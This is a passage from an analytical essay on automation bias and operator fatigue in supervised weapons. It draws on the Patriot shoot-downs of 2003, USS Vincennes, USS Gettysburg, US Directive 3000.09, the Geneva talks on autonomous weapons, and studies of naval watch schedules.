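Putting the launchers on standby was meant to give the protection of approval mode while the software stayed in automatic. This meant that the order to get the launchers ready was in effect an order to fire, and the person who gave it either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. The same could happen at a sentry post that left a gun in veto mode and relied on a safety catch to stop it firing. An operator who released the catch as a precaution might then have only seconds to stop the shot.

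An Army board later recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not cancelling the engagement after launch. Hawley thinks the board relied on hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. The Air Force, which controls Patriot's fire, reacted by withdrawing the batteries' authority to shoot, even in self-defence. Hawley argues that this effectively took Patriot out of the war, since a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask permission. No more Iraqi missiles came within range, so the restriction was never tested.

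Hawley's account of the case contains nothing about how much the crews or the tactical director had slept.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance over the whole campaign. Nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened areas Patriot was defending, and the batteries engaged all nine. The Board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

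Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or roughly 4,600 for every missile Patriot engaged. The Board rounds this to 4,000 to one. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in this war, so its crews should have left alone almost everything its radars picked up.

There are two ways to express how often they failed to do so:

*friendly aircraft shot down per flight = 2 ÷ 41,000 ≈ 1 in 20,000*

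*share of engagements that brought down a friendly aircraft = 2 ÷ (9 + 2) ≈ 18 percent*

The top figure would be fairly comforting to a pilot, but a crew about to fire should care about the other one, because nearly one engagement in five destroyed a friendly aircraft. The same effect produced the many false alerts at the invented sentry post, where harmless movements vastly outnumbered intruders. The Board adds that about 60 batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a tiny failure rate could lead to a shoot-down.

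The nine successes also do not show that the crews supervised the system well. The software was right about those missiles, so a crew that approved everything without looking would have done just as well.

The Board identified three shortfalls. First, encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had shown the resolve to fix it. Second, Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar aircraft did not share a single picture of the airspace, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Third, Patriot was largely automatic, and its crews were trained to trust its software. That would suit a heavy missile attack, in which hesitation is the main danger, but in 2003 there were few missiles and a great many friendly aircraft. The Board recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support it.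 Its public summary does not mention crew rest, and the full report is classified.

### Hawley's diagnosis

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked how a crew could be vigilant at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The question reached Hawley, who was not surprised by the shoot-downs. He had warned the Army in a 1992 paper about how it planned to use Patriot's automatic mode.

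Hawley explains that Patriot's engineers adapted that mode from Safeguard, a system built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard could reasonably do nearly everything by itself, because almost nothing else would be up there and a moment's delay could be catastrophic. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft and radar tracks that are hard to identify. Hawley calls its software "brittle", meaning that it copes badly with unusual or unclear situations. Once the crew had selected automatic mode, they also had few chances to influence what the system did.

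When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews needed that mode in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step. Hawley says that the Army was so pleased with Patriot after the war that it ignored reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, and then reduced both the experience and the training of its crews.

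Hawley blames the shoot-downs on three failings that reinforced one another. The Army taught crews to trust the system without question. Its training consisted largely of rote drills, and crews who could perform them qualified for duty whether or not they could handle an unfamiliar situation. Automation had also changed the operators' job from working through each engagement to watching the system do it, which gave them less practice at the skills they would need to catch its mistakes. In his view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever mode it is in.

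Hawley's claims about trust and training are well supported, although he is hardly neutral, because he had predicted the disasters he is explaining. The British board found that crews learned to trust the system and had not focused on false alarms, and the Defense Science Board also criticised the trust that the Army taught.

The evidence for boredom is much weaker. General Vane asked about vigilance, but the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado noticed the symbol, queried the track and fired, all within about a minute. In Hawley's version of the F/A-18 case, the tactical director responded promptly to a missile that didn't exist. Both crews reacted to false signals rather than missing real ones through inattention. Sentry operators might well have a vigilance problem, but the Patriot shoot-downs are poor evidence for it.

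Afterwards, the Army accepted that the system could be wrong, added more oversight of decisions to fire and began teaching crews how to question a classification. But by 2017 it had not substantially lengthened the training, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became expert. Hawley reports that when operational tests of new Patriot software departed from the script, crews still made the kinds of mistakes they had made in 2003.

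### USS Vincennes

In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with the Aegis combat system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. Accounts conflict over what Aegis showed the crew. In some, it misidentified the airliner and the crew believed it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), states that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, while the crew reported it as military and descending.

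Whether the aircraft was climbing is easier to check than whether the crew had been told it was civilian. Its altitude was a measurement, so the ship's recorded data could show whether the crew had the right figure in front of them. Its identity may not have been supplied by the system. According to the CSET study, Aegis can label aircraft automatically, but it also has a manual setting in which the crew assign the label from the aircraft's speed, position, IFF reply and other signals. The study does not specify which setting the Vincennes was using. If it was the manual one, "Aegis identified a civilian aircraft" can only mean that the crew had the data to work it out.

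The CSET study is a secondary account of the incident, so it cannot settle the dispute by itself. The type of error depends on which version is true.

| What Aegis provided | What the crew did | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong identification | Believed it | Commission error |
| Correct information | Saw it and rejected it | Algorithm aversion |
| Correct information | Misread it or never took it in | A failure of perception, with no decision to trust or distrust the machine |

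Kahn and colleagues present the case as bias against automation, which would put it in the middle row. But they also write that the crew "did not seem to recognize the information", and operators cannot reject a reading they have not taken in. If their facts are right, the bottom row fits better, and the crew resembled the students in the spacecraft experiments who opened the correct readings but remembered something else.

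The remedies differ too. An operator who misreads a climbing aircraft as a descending one probably needs a clearer display, or a colleague who reads the altitude separately. More scepticism about the machine would not help with that error.

The CSET study attributes the crew's failure to extreme stress. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian ships at the same time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another US warship, USS Stark, the year before. The study does not discuss crew rest, and these pressures are not evidence that the crew had lost sleep.

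### How the Army ran Patriot and the Navy ran Aegis

Kahn and colleagues use Patriot and Aegis to argue that an organisation can build automation bias into the way it uses a machine. Both systems can leave identification to the crew or do it automatically, and both can either recommend a target or engage it unless someone intervenes. The main difference was in what the two services told their crews to do.

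| | Army and Patriot | Navy and Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Doctrine favoured human decisions |
| Identifying aircraft | Crews learned to trust the software's classification | Several qualified sailors took part, and could identify aircraft by hand even in an automatic mode |
| Training and certification | Rote drills that led to a place in the crew rotation | A 1991 manual described training as never-ending and warned that IFF could fail |
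| Setting the automatic mode | Army guidance set the default before the battle | The ship could activate automatic functions separately or together |

The last row is incomplete because the study does not state who on an Aegis ship has the authority to turn on automatic engagement, or whether that person needs permission. A captain who must approve each change has much more control than one who leaves the setting to whoever is on watch. For a sentry gun, who holds this authority may matter as much as the choice of mode.

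The Army's default does not fully explain the 2003 incidents. Kahn and colleagues report that Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of them, so a person confirmed the wrong target. Requiring a person's approval did little good when that person had been trained to give it.

The Navy was not consistently sceptical either. In its 1991 manual, it warned crews that a missing IFF reply might mean faulty equipment, and told them to get aircraft close enough to check. But if time was short and the right reply did not come, crews had to assume the contact was an enemy. The Patriot crew reasoned the same way about the Tornado.

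The manual also came out three years after the Vincennes shot down the airliner, so it is weak evidence of what that crew had learned, and it may even contain lessons from the disaster. The broader comparison is hard to judge because it rests on very few accidents and the two services faced different threats. Kahn and colleagues argue convincingly that the same technology can give operators quite different jobs, but they do not show, or claim to show, that the Navy's version was safer.

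### USS Gettysburg

A month after CSET published that comparison, the Navy had an accident that looked similar to the Army's. Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet after its two crew had ejected. The other passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's crew had mistaken the jet they hit for an anti-ship cruise missile fired by Yemen's Houthi forces.

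They had good reason to fear such missiles. The strike group was under attack and had shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. The mix of real threats and friendly aircraft was therefore quite different from that in Iraq in 2003.

Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation, reports that the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions failed for about three hours that evening. The strike group then reassigned some returning jets to defend against incoming drones and missiles, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain. Later, observers on the ship believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets appeared as "unknown". Investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that the network and IFF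 were working.

Several of the ship's watchstanders told investigators that IFF had failed repeatedly during the deployment, yet those on duty that night did not know it was out of action. Complacency is therefore only part of the explanation, because people cannot allow for a fault they don't know about. The ship needed a way to tell each new watch what had broken. Sentry operators also need a way to pass on what they learn, such as that the infrared camera mislabels people in fog, when they hand over to the next operator.

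The crew had also reduced the ship's radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead was having equipment trouble. The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group for only seven of the 45 days before the accident, so its crew had little practice working with the people who could have corrected them.

After the cruiser fired, someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain still gave no order to cease or hold fire for almost five minutes. The ship had also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire on it. A strike group lawyer was among the first to notice that friendly tracks had appeared where the supposed missile had been.

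The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists three contributing factors: too little joint training, a lack of cohesion across the strike group, and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when something looks wrong. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators also found the crew relied too heavily on information from the ship's technology. The investigators put most of the blame on the captain because they judged his decision to fire wrong given the information available to him, but they also found that his team had been unable to help him regain an accurate picture of the situation.

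The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting problems in Aegis software, including an IFF fault that affected other ships. So both the software and the crew's performance needed correcting, even though the Navy's culture was supposed to favour human judgement.

According to a Business Insider article reposted by Ubirata Online, the investigation noted that fatigue "may have played a role". The Navy's summary of the accident does not list fatigue among the contributing factors, and parts of the published investigation are blacked out. Navy investigators made much firmer findings about sleep after two destroyers collided with other vessels in 2017, killing 17 sailors. They found that the crews were regularly deprived of sleep.

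### Is the operator's job impossible?

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), the international security researchers Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue from accidents like these that automation leaves air defence operators with a role that is minimal but impossibly complex. The machine does most of the detecting, tracking and classifying, so the operator may only have to agree or press stop. But to do that well, the operator must understand, often in seconds, how the machine reached its answer and what is happening outside.

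The Tornado case fits this description closely. To get its one decision right, the Patriot crew needed to suspect that the software's criteria were too broad, that a missing IFF reply meant little and that a friendly aircraft was returning on that route. Their training had not prepared them to doubt the criteria, and their missing communications equipment made it much harder to know about the aircraft. If Bode and Watts are right, the person kept in such a position is mainly there to be blamed when the system fails.

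The usual reply is that better organisation can make the job possible. Hawley points to air traffic control, nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers, where people do complex and dangerous work with few accidents. Researchers call these high-reliability organisations, whose members expect things to go wrong and look for small errors before they combine. Kahn and colleagues also recommend borrowing from this model.

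The British board thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have led the Patriot crew to recognise the Tornado as friendly, even without a working IFF. Delivering radios and loading codes, both ordinary administrative tasks, could have helped without requiring exceptional ability from the crew.

But organisations also create complexity. Commanders put Patriot's launchers on standby to prevent another accident, but in Hawley's account this helped to cause one. High reliability also has to be maintained. Hawley treats carrier flight-deck work as a model of it, yet the Truman lost two more F/A-18s later in the same deployment. One rolled off the ship after a brake failure and poor communication between control stations. The other went into the sea when an arresting cable failed, which investigators attributed to inadequate maintenance and training.

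Hawley's view falls between the two positions. He recommends better preparation and more cautious use, but he also says it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He is no longer sure what "adequately trained" would mean for such a job.

The argument from complexity is weaker in one respect for a sentry gun facing people on foot, because the operator often has minutes to consult someone and a small post can keep track of its own patrols far more easily than a coalition can track 41,000 flights. But it is stronger in another, because there may be nobody who can identify a stranger approaching a fence. In the Patriot case, somebody on the crew's own side knew that the aircraft was a Tornado, and better organisation could have got that information to the crew.

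## What do military and international rules ask of the operator?

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado followed their rules of engagement, which specified when they could fire. Other rules cover how armies should design, test and staff such a weapon before a crew uses it. The most important are a US military directive, a political declaration that the United States promoted, and a draft that governments have negotiated in Geneva.

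### The US directive

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the most detailed of the three, but it applies only to the US military. Its central requirement is that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary does not define "appropriate", and the directive does not require a person to approve each shot.

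The directive classifies a gun that can only work in approval mode as "semi-autonomous", because it engages only targets that an operator has selected. A gun in veto mode is an "operator-supervised autonomous weapon system". Its operator must be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

That condition is harder to meet at a fence than in air defence against a wave of drones. An air defence operator might notice a mistake after the first shot and still prevent most of the harm. If a sentry gun is aimed at a farmer, the first burst is already unacceptable, so the operator has to stop the gun before it fires. But the definition concerns what the design allows, so a ten-second countdown with a working stop button could arguably satisfy it, even if few operators could use those ten seconds well at four in the morning.

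The directive has four main requirements that bear on the operator's work:

- The interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators", show the state of the system, and make clear which actions belong to the operator and which to the machine.
- Each military service must certify that its operators have trained in what the system can do and how to use it.
- Testers must try the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts.
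- Operators and commanders must use the weapon with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, the safety rules and the rules of engagement.

The first of these addresses a real cause of accidents. If Hawley is right about the F/A-18, a display that made the effect of the "ready" order obvious might have saved the pilot.

### Which sentry guns need a senior review

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. In the second review they check, among other things, that the interface, doctrine and training allow operators to exercise judgement. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

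Some weapons are exempt, including operator-supervised systems that defend "installations with personnel" against sudden or massed attacks and engage only "materiel targets" (equipment, not people). The table applies the directive's text to the kinds of armed sentry system described earlier, assuming the US military wanted to field them for the first time.

| Weapon | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Gun that can only work in approval mode | No |
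| Gun with approval, veto and unsupervised settings | Yes |
| Gun that fires at people in veto mode | Yes |
| Gun that defends a staffed base against missiles or drones in veto mode | No |

The second row describes the Super aEgis II. It would need a review even if every user kept to the approval setting, because the directive exempts a semi-autonomous weapon only if it has no mode meant for autonomous use. This rule is sensible because a tired operator or a worried commander can change a setting in seconds. Unfortunately, the accompanying flow chart is looser. It exempts a weapon that is "only intended to be used" as semi-autonomous, which a buyer could claim about a gun with an unused veto setting.

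The exemption for bases was already in the 2012 version of the Department of Defense directive, which allowed supervised weapons to defend staffed installations "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". Both that version and the current one therefore set stricter rules for guns aimed at people than for guns aimed at missiles.

But a "materiel target" can have people inside, as the Tornado did, and the exemption from senior review also covers the attacks that leave an operator the least time to think. A new weapon designed to defend a base as Patriot does could probably skip that review, but it would still have to meet the requirements on testing, training, interfaces and legal review.

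### Has the directive changed?

The 2023 text was still in force in June 2026, when President Trump issued a memorandum on AI in national security. According to Edwards (2026), in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, it told agencies to adopt AI faster and ordered the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, to update its policies. *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of a Bloomberg report, puts the deadline for the policy on autonomous weapons at 90 days, which would have ended in early September. No replacement for the directive seems to have been published since then. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued in July for updating the directive's definitions.

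Other guidance has already changed. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, without announcing it, a new doctrine on choosing targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, another version of the Bloomberg report, quotes the doctrine's description of possible future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine contrasts these with current practice, in which a person initiates the action. For a sentry gun, that would be a move from approval mode towards veto mode. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Both statements can be true, because the official was describing the present.

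The Pentagon is also trying to field counter-drone weapons faster. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that a memo signed on 28 September 2026 calls for legal reviews of these weapons to be finished within ten days of reviewers receiving the necessary information. It also stops the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a change creates new risk. The memo does not change the rules on using the weapons, and it counts a delivery as a success only if trained people can use the system lawfully and safely. Still, the operator's job could differ greatly between two deployments that count as the same use. For example, a gun tested by day with a rested crew might go to a base where two people share the night shifts.

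### The political declaration

The United States launched the legally non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. Under one of its provisions, states should train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its capabilities and limits well enough to make judgements that fit the situation and to mitigate the risk of automation bias. More than 50 governments had endorsed the declaration by late 2024, including those of Britain and South Korea, but China and Russia had not.

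The provision covers people who approve a system's use as well as those who operate it, so it should apply to the commander at a sentry post.

### The Geneva texts

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The treaty's members set up a Group of Governmental Experts to discuss lethal autonomous weapons. Since 2024 the group has worked on a "rolling text", a draft that its chair revises between meetings.

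The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs meeting page lists a revised version of the GGE on LAWS's rolling text, dated 12 May 2025, which dealt with detecting and mitigating automation bias. By December, the *Rolling text* (2025) included a recommendation to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias", but did not specify any measures for doing so. In a statement to the group, Stop Killer Robots welcomed the recognition of the problem but asked governments to discuss where in the use of a weapon the bias would arise and what could prevent it.

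The December text also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States should, among other things:

- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations;
- limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements;
- make sure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time;
- train operators and give them interfaces they can understand.

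A fixed gun easily meets some of these conditions because it stays in one place and covers a known strip of ground. The limit on duration restricts how long the weapon may work autonomously. It does not address operator fatigue, because the commander can still make the operator's watch any length.

The text has limited reach at a sentry post for two reasons. First, it covers weapons that identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator". A gun in approval mode therefore seems to fall outside it, because the operator intervenes by approving each request. This would be true even if the operator approved every request without looking. Second, the law the text is based on applies to armed conflict. A guard at a border in peacetime falls mainly under human rights law, which allows deliberate killing only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life.

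In 2025 the chair asked governments whether control could sometimes be indirect, exercised before the weapon selects its target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. At a fence, this might mean that an officer sets the firing zone and target types at noon, without watching the screen afterwards. A rested officer with time to think may well decide better than an exhausted operator with ten seconds, and for incoming missiles there is often no alternative. But the officer cannot know at noon whether a civilian, such as a farmer looking for a lost goat, will enter the zone that night.

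In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch objected that the draft had become weaker. It criticised the deletion of some earlier language on human control and called for an explicit ban on weapons that inherently lack such control. The December version recommends human control but does not make clear that a weapon without it is unlawful. Türkiye, by contrast, said that the final text should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control", according to a United Nations transcript.

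The experts circulated another version in June 2026 and adopted their final report by consensus at their last session, which ended on 4 September. The UNODA page for 2026 lists both documents. Some of the wording may have changed since December. The report did not settle whether its elements would become a treaty.

That question went to the convention's review conference in November, where any country could block a decision. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules, but they failed. On 21 November the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted negotiations on binding rules to begin by the end of 2026. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking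 stronger language.

Nothing agreed in Geneva has yet created a new legal duty towards the operator of a sentry gun or the people in front of it.

### What a rule on training leaves out

The directive, the declaration and the December text do not mention fatigue, the length of a watch or crew rest, so a weapon can comply with all three without any check on whether its operator is rested. Armies may have rules on rest elsewhere, such as in general service regulations.

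Some of the wording could cover fatigue. The directive requires tests under "realistic operational conditions", and the Geneva draft recommends realistic simulations. For a sentry post, a realistic test would surely include the last two hours of a night watch. But an engineer thinking about rain, dust and jamming would also consider an afternoon test with a rested crew realistic.

Training can help with some tasks, such as reading infrared pictures and recognising false alarms, but it has limits even for rested people. In the spacecraft experiments, many trained students accepted a wrong diagnosis despite a warning that the aid could fail.

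A training rule also doesn't change conditions outside the operator's control. An operator who passed every course and was certified in March may, in November, be working a sixth consecutive night alone, supervising three guns because a colleague is ill. The certificate is still valid, though training on automation bias is unlikely to help much if the operator has been awake for 20 hours. The commander can shorten the watch, send a second person or switch off a gun, but the operator usually can't.

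Airline regulators require pilots to train and also limit how long they may be on duty. The rules for autonomous weapons so far require operators to train but do not limit their time on duty.

### Is human supervision a requirement, a safeguard or a formality?

Governments and researchers disagree about why an operator is needed. Whether an operator could do what each side expects depends largely on the time available. The times in this table come from the engagements described earlier.

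| Situation | Time | What a tired operator can probably do |
|---|---|---|
| A person walks in from a kilometre away | 12 minutes | compare the cameras, challenge the person, call the patrol |
| A person runs at the fence from 100 metres | 20 seconds | take one good look |
| A gun in veto mode starts its countdown | 10 seconds | press stop on a suspicion, or let it run |
| A missile approaches an air defence battery such as Rapier | 6 seconds | very little, except by having chosen the mode beforehand |

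If a check takes about as long as it took the Berlin students at night, a tired person has enough time to do it properly only in the first situation.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, regards human control as a requirement. It told the review conference that "life-and-death decisions" must never pass to machines, as quoted in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Guterres has taken the same view in calling for binding rules. The legal argument is that the law of war places its duties on people. Someone has to judge whether a particular person is a lawful target at that moment, and a machine cannot bear that duty or be held accountable for the judgement. The moral argument is that nobody should be killed without another person having considered whether to spare them.

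The walking figure fits this view, since even a tired operator can consider the case for several minutes. In the ten-second countdown, a person is present but may not have considered anything. If the requirement is meant seriously, the army must not use a gun against people where its operator cannot consider the case. The ICRC's *Working paper on critical elements for inclusion in a legally binding instrument* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning and recommends banning autonomous weapons that target humans directly, whoever is supervising them.

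That ban would cover a gun in veto mode at a fence, but not a gun in approval mode whose operator always agrees, which does not count as autonomous. Supporters of human control therefore also need a standard for the quality of an approval, and the drafts so far include little beyond training and a clear display.

*Redefining Human Control*, a 2018 study by Larry Lewis for CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military, argues that rules should aim to reduce mistaken engagements. People in full control of their weapons have often killed civilians and their own side by mistake, so having a person pull the trigger does not rule out such mistakes. Human control is one safeguard among several, and much of it happens before the decision to fire, in planning, intelligence and information sharing.

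The Tornado case supports Lewis's view, since a person approved that shot and several of the safeguards that failed had nothing to do with the trigger. The directive is also consistent with his view, since it requires the military to reduce the probability of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels". At a sentry post, Lewis's approach would focus on background work such as keeping the map of patrols up to date.

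The trouble is that mistaken engagements at a sentry post are hard to count. If a gun has fired ten times without a mistake, the true error rate could still be as high as 26 percent:

*(1 − 0.26)¹⁰ ≈ 0.05*

With that error rate, ten engagements in a row without a mistake would still happen about one time in twenty, and most guns will fire far fewer than ten times. An army may also never learn that the person it shot was unarmed, or may not want to find out. The Geneva draft requires states to have internal mechanisms for investigating incidents that may have been unlawful, but a standard based on outcomes would need a much fuller record and tests with staged intruders.

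An outcome standard could also lead to removing the operator. If a tired person with ten seconds to decide stops as many correct shots as wrong ones, the figures might favour letting the machine fire unsupervised. This could be right when the target is a missile, but when the target is a person at a fence, it would be an odd response to a problem the army could solve by giving the operator more time.

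*Hands on the Trigger*, a paper from April 2026, takes the bleakest view, that supervision becomes a formality in combat. The Patriot record partly supports this, because a crew trained to trust the software and given a minute to decide can approve a shot without exercising any judgement of its own. Under the new US targeting doctrine, AI is expected to "increase the tempo of operations", which would leave operators even less time.

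The claim goes too far if it is meant to cover all supervision. Most nights at a sentry post are nothing like combat, and the Berlin students and the West Point cadets often rejected the machine's wrong answers in calmer conditions. The claim is much more convincing for the countdown, or for an attack in which six figures run at the fence together.

If human supervision would be only a formality in some situation, armies should not use these guns there. One could instead argue for removing the operator, since a formality costs money and protects nobody, but for a weapon pointed at people, not using it is the better choice. The army also partly controls the time pressure at a fence, because it decides how far out the cameras cover, whether there is a countdown and how long it lasts.

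### Blaming the operator

Suppose the gun shoots a farmer in veto mode, and the log shows that the operator had ten seconds to press stop and did not. An inquiry could easily conclude that the operator failed.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In the same way, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame when an automated system fails, which protects its makers and the people who decided how to use it. Bode and Watts have a similar worry about air defence crews.

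It is fair to blame an operator for a wrong shot only if several things were true at the time. The operator must have had:

1. information that could have revealed the mistake;
2. enough time to look at it and act;
3. a control that worked, and permission to use it;
4. a reasonable chance of being alert, given the watch and the sleep the army allowed.

An operator who had twelve minutes and a clear picture but never zoomed in is responsible for that choice. An operator who had ten seconds, a blurred grey image and four hours' sleep in two days had little control over the outcome. Responsibility for a death in that case lies more with whoever chose veto mode, drew up the roster or accepted a countdown that nobody had tested on tired people.

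Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control. Under the December text, however, states "must" ensure individual accountability but only "should" provide understandable interfaces and training. A government could meet the requirement, neglect the recommendation, and then punish someone who never had the interface or training to do better.

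The opposite risk is that no one is held responsible, if the operator can blame the roster, the commander can blame the manufacturer, and the manufacturer can blame the army's choice of settings. Soldiers who expect to be held responsible for a shot also have a reason to check carefully before firing. Criminal law is of limited help, because a war crime generally requires intent or something close to it, and a tired person's honest mistake involves neither.

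Assigning responsibility in advance would reduce both risks. The operator would be responsible for the check, and a named commander for the mode, the length of the watch and the number of guns per operator. Investigators would then need to know how many seconds the operator had, what was on the screen, who had set the mode and how long the operator had been awake.

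## Which changes to duty, training and displays keep the check alive?

Kahn and colleagues sort the remedies for automation bias into training, design and processes. None of these can replace lost sleep, so the roster comes first, and the commander responsible for it needs to know how long a watch should be.

### Short watches or unbroken sleep

In the laboratory, most of the decline in detection happens in the first half hour. No army can bring in a new crew that often, but two people on the same watch can trade seats. The length and start time of the whole watch are separate questions, and some of the best field data on them come from US Navy ships.

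On the Navy's 3/9 schedule, a sailor has three hours on watch and nine off, and so stands the same two watches every day. The 5/15 schedule, with five hours on and 15 off, repeats every 20 hours, so each watch starts four hours earlier than the day before. The Naval Postgraduate School, which studies crew fatigue, compares 5/15 to jet lag and expects it to exhaust a crew quickly.

Guzzetti, Matsangas and colleagues (2025), in *The Sleep Regularity Index*, reanalysed about a week of wrist-monitor data from each of 218 sailors on four ships in June 2017. The index compares each moment with the same clock time a day later. Being asleep both times counts as a match, and so does being awake both times:

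*index = 200 × (share of moments that match) − 100*

| Schedule (sailors) | Crews needed | Handovers a day | Regularity index | Typical stretch of sleep | Sleep a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/9 (70) | 4 | 8 | 72 | 3.9 hours | 6.6 hours |
| 6/18 (13) | 4 | 4 | 70 | 4.9 hours | 7.0 hours |
| 5/15 (57) | 4 | about 5 | 43 | 4.7 hours | 6.9 hours |
| 7 on, 5 off, 5 on, 7 off (16) | 2 | 4 | 66 | 3.4 hours | 6.8 hours |

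An index of 43 means that about 72 percent of moments match, and an index of 72 means that 86 percent do. So on 5/15, a sailor's sleep and waking differed from one day to the next for nearly seven hours out of 24, compared with about three and a half on 3/9. Sailors on 5/15 slept about as long as the others, so a commander who counted only hours of sleep would have missed the difference.

The Naval Postgraduate School wanted 3/9 (three hours on watch, nine off) to become the norm because shorter watches help people concentrate, according to Navy Times' *Navy experts call for more sleep for ship crews* (2015). But 97 percent of the sailors on 3/9 split their sleep, and 3/9 needs twice as many handovers as 6/18 (six hours on, eighteen off). At each handover, the outgoing operator may forget to pass on a warning, such as that a camera is mislabelling people in fog.

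For a sentry post, a 6/18 schedule (six hours on, 18 off) looks like the better choice if two people share each watch and trade seats during it. They work the same hours every day, have time for one long sleep, and don't have to watch a fence for six hours without a break. The evidence is modest. Only 13 sailors were on 6/18, the schedules weren't randomly assigned, and the study measured sleep, not how well sailors noticed things on watch.

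### Policies that did not produce sleep

In December 2020 the Navy's surface forces issued an instruction to schedule watches and sleep for consistent hours each day and to protect the sleep periods, according to Military Times' *Surface fleet rolls out revised instruction to get sailors better rest* (2021). The Navy's 2021 handbook set a minimum of 7.5 hours of sleep a day, ideally with six hours unbroken, or five plus a two-hour nap, according to the Alaska Veterans Museum's summary.

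Two years later the Navy told Congress that its surface sailors were getting 5.25 hours of sleep on average. *Navy Readiness* (2023), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compares this with a standard of 7.5 hours available for sleep. The standard measures time available rather than time asleep, but that explains only part of the gap of more than two hours. GAO also blames crew shortfalls and uncomfortable mattresses.

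Staff shortages matter most at a small post. If six trained operators keep one seat filled around the clock, each works four hours a day. With two on leave and one ill, the other three each work eight, not counting any guard duty, maintenance or paperwork. A rule about sleep won't help them unless someone also has the authority to close the post, borrow an operator or switch off a gun.

If a commander cuts sleep to make up the difference, the loss in performance can soon outweigh the extra hours of work. Belenky and colleagues describe a computer model of an artillery company that slept four, five, six or seven hours a night. At first, the company delivered a larger number of accurate rounds on four hours of sleep than on seven, because it had three more hours a day to work. By the third day, it delivered fewer. This was a model, not a field trial, and a sentry post's output is not measured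 in rounds.

Operators may not notice their own fatigue. Soldiers who regularly sleep too little typically believe they are fine, according to a US Army manual described in *Army gives its official support time honored practice of field napping* (2020). Asking "are you all right to go on?" at the start of a watch is therefore a weak safeguard.

GAO's *Military Readiness* (2024) found that for over a decade most US service members had reported six hours of sleep or less, although the Defense Department recommends at least seven. In February 2026 the department formally made a working group the focal point for overseeing its fatigue efforts, but this does not add operators to any roster.

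### Why a bed beside the guns is not enough

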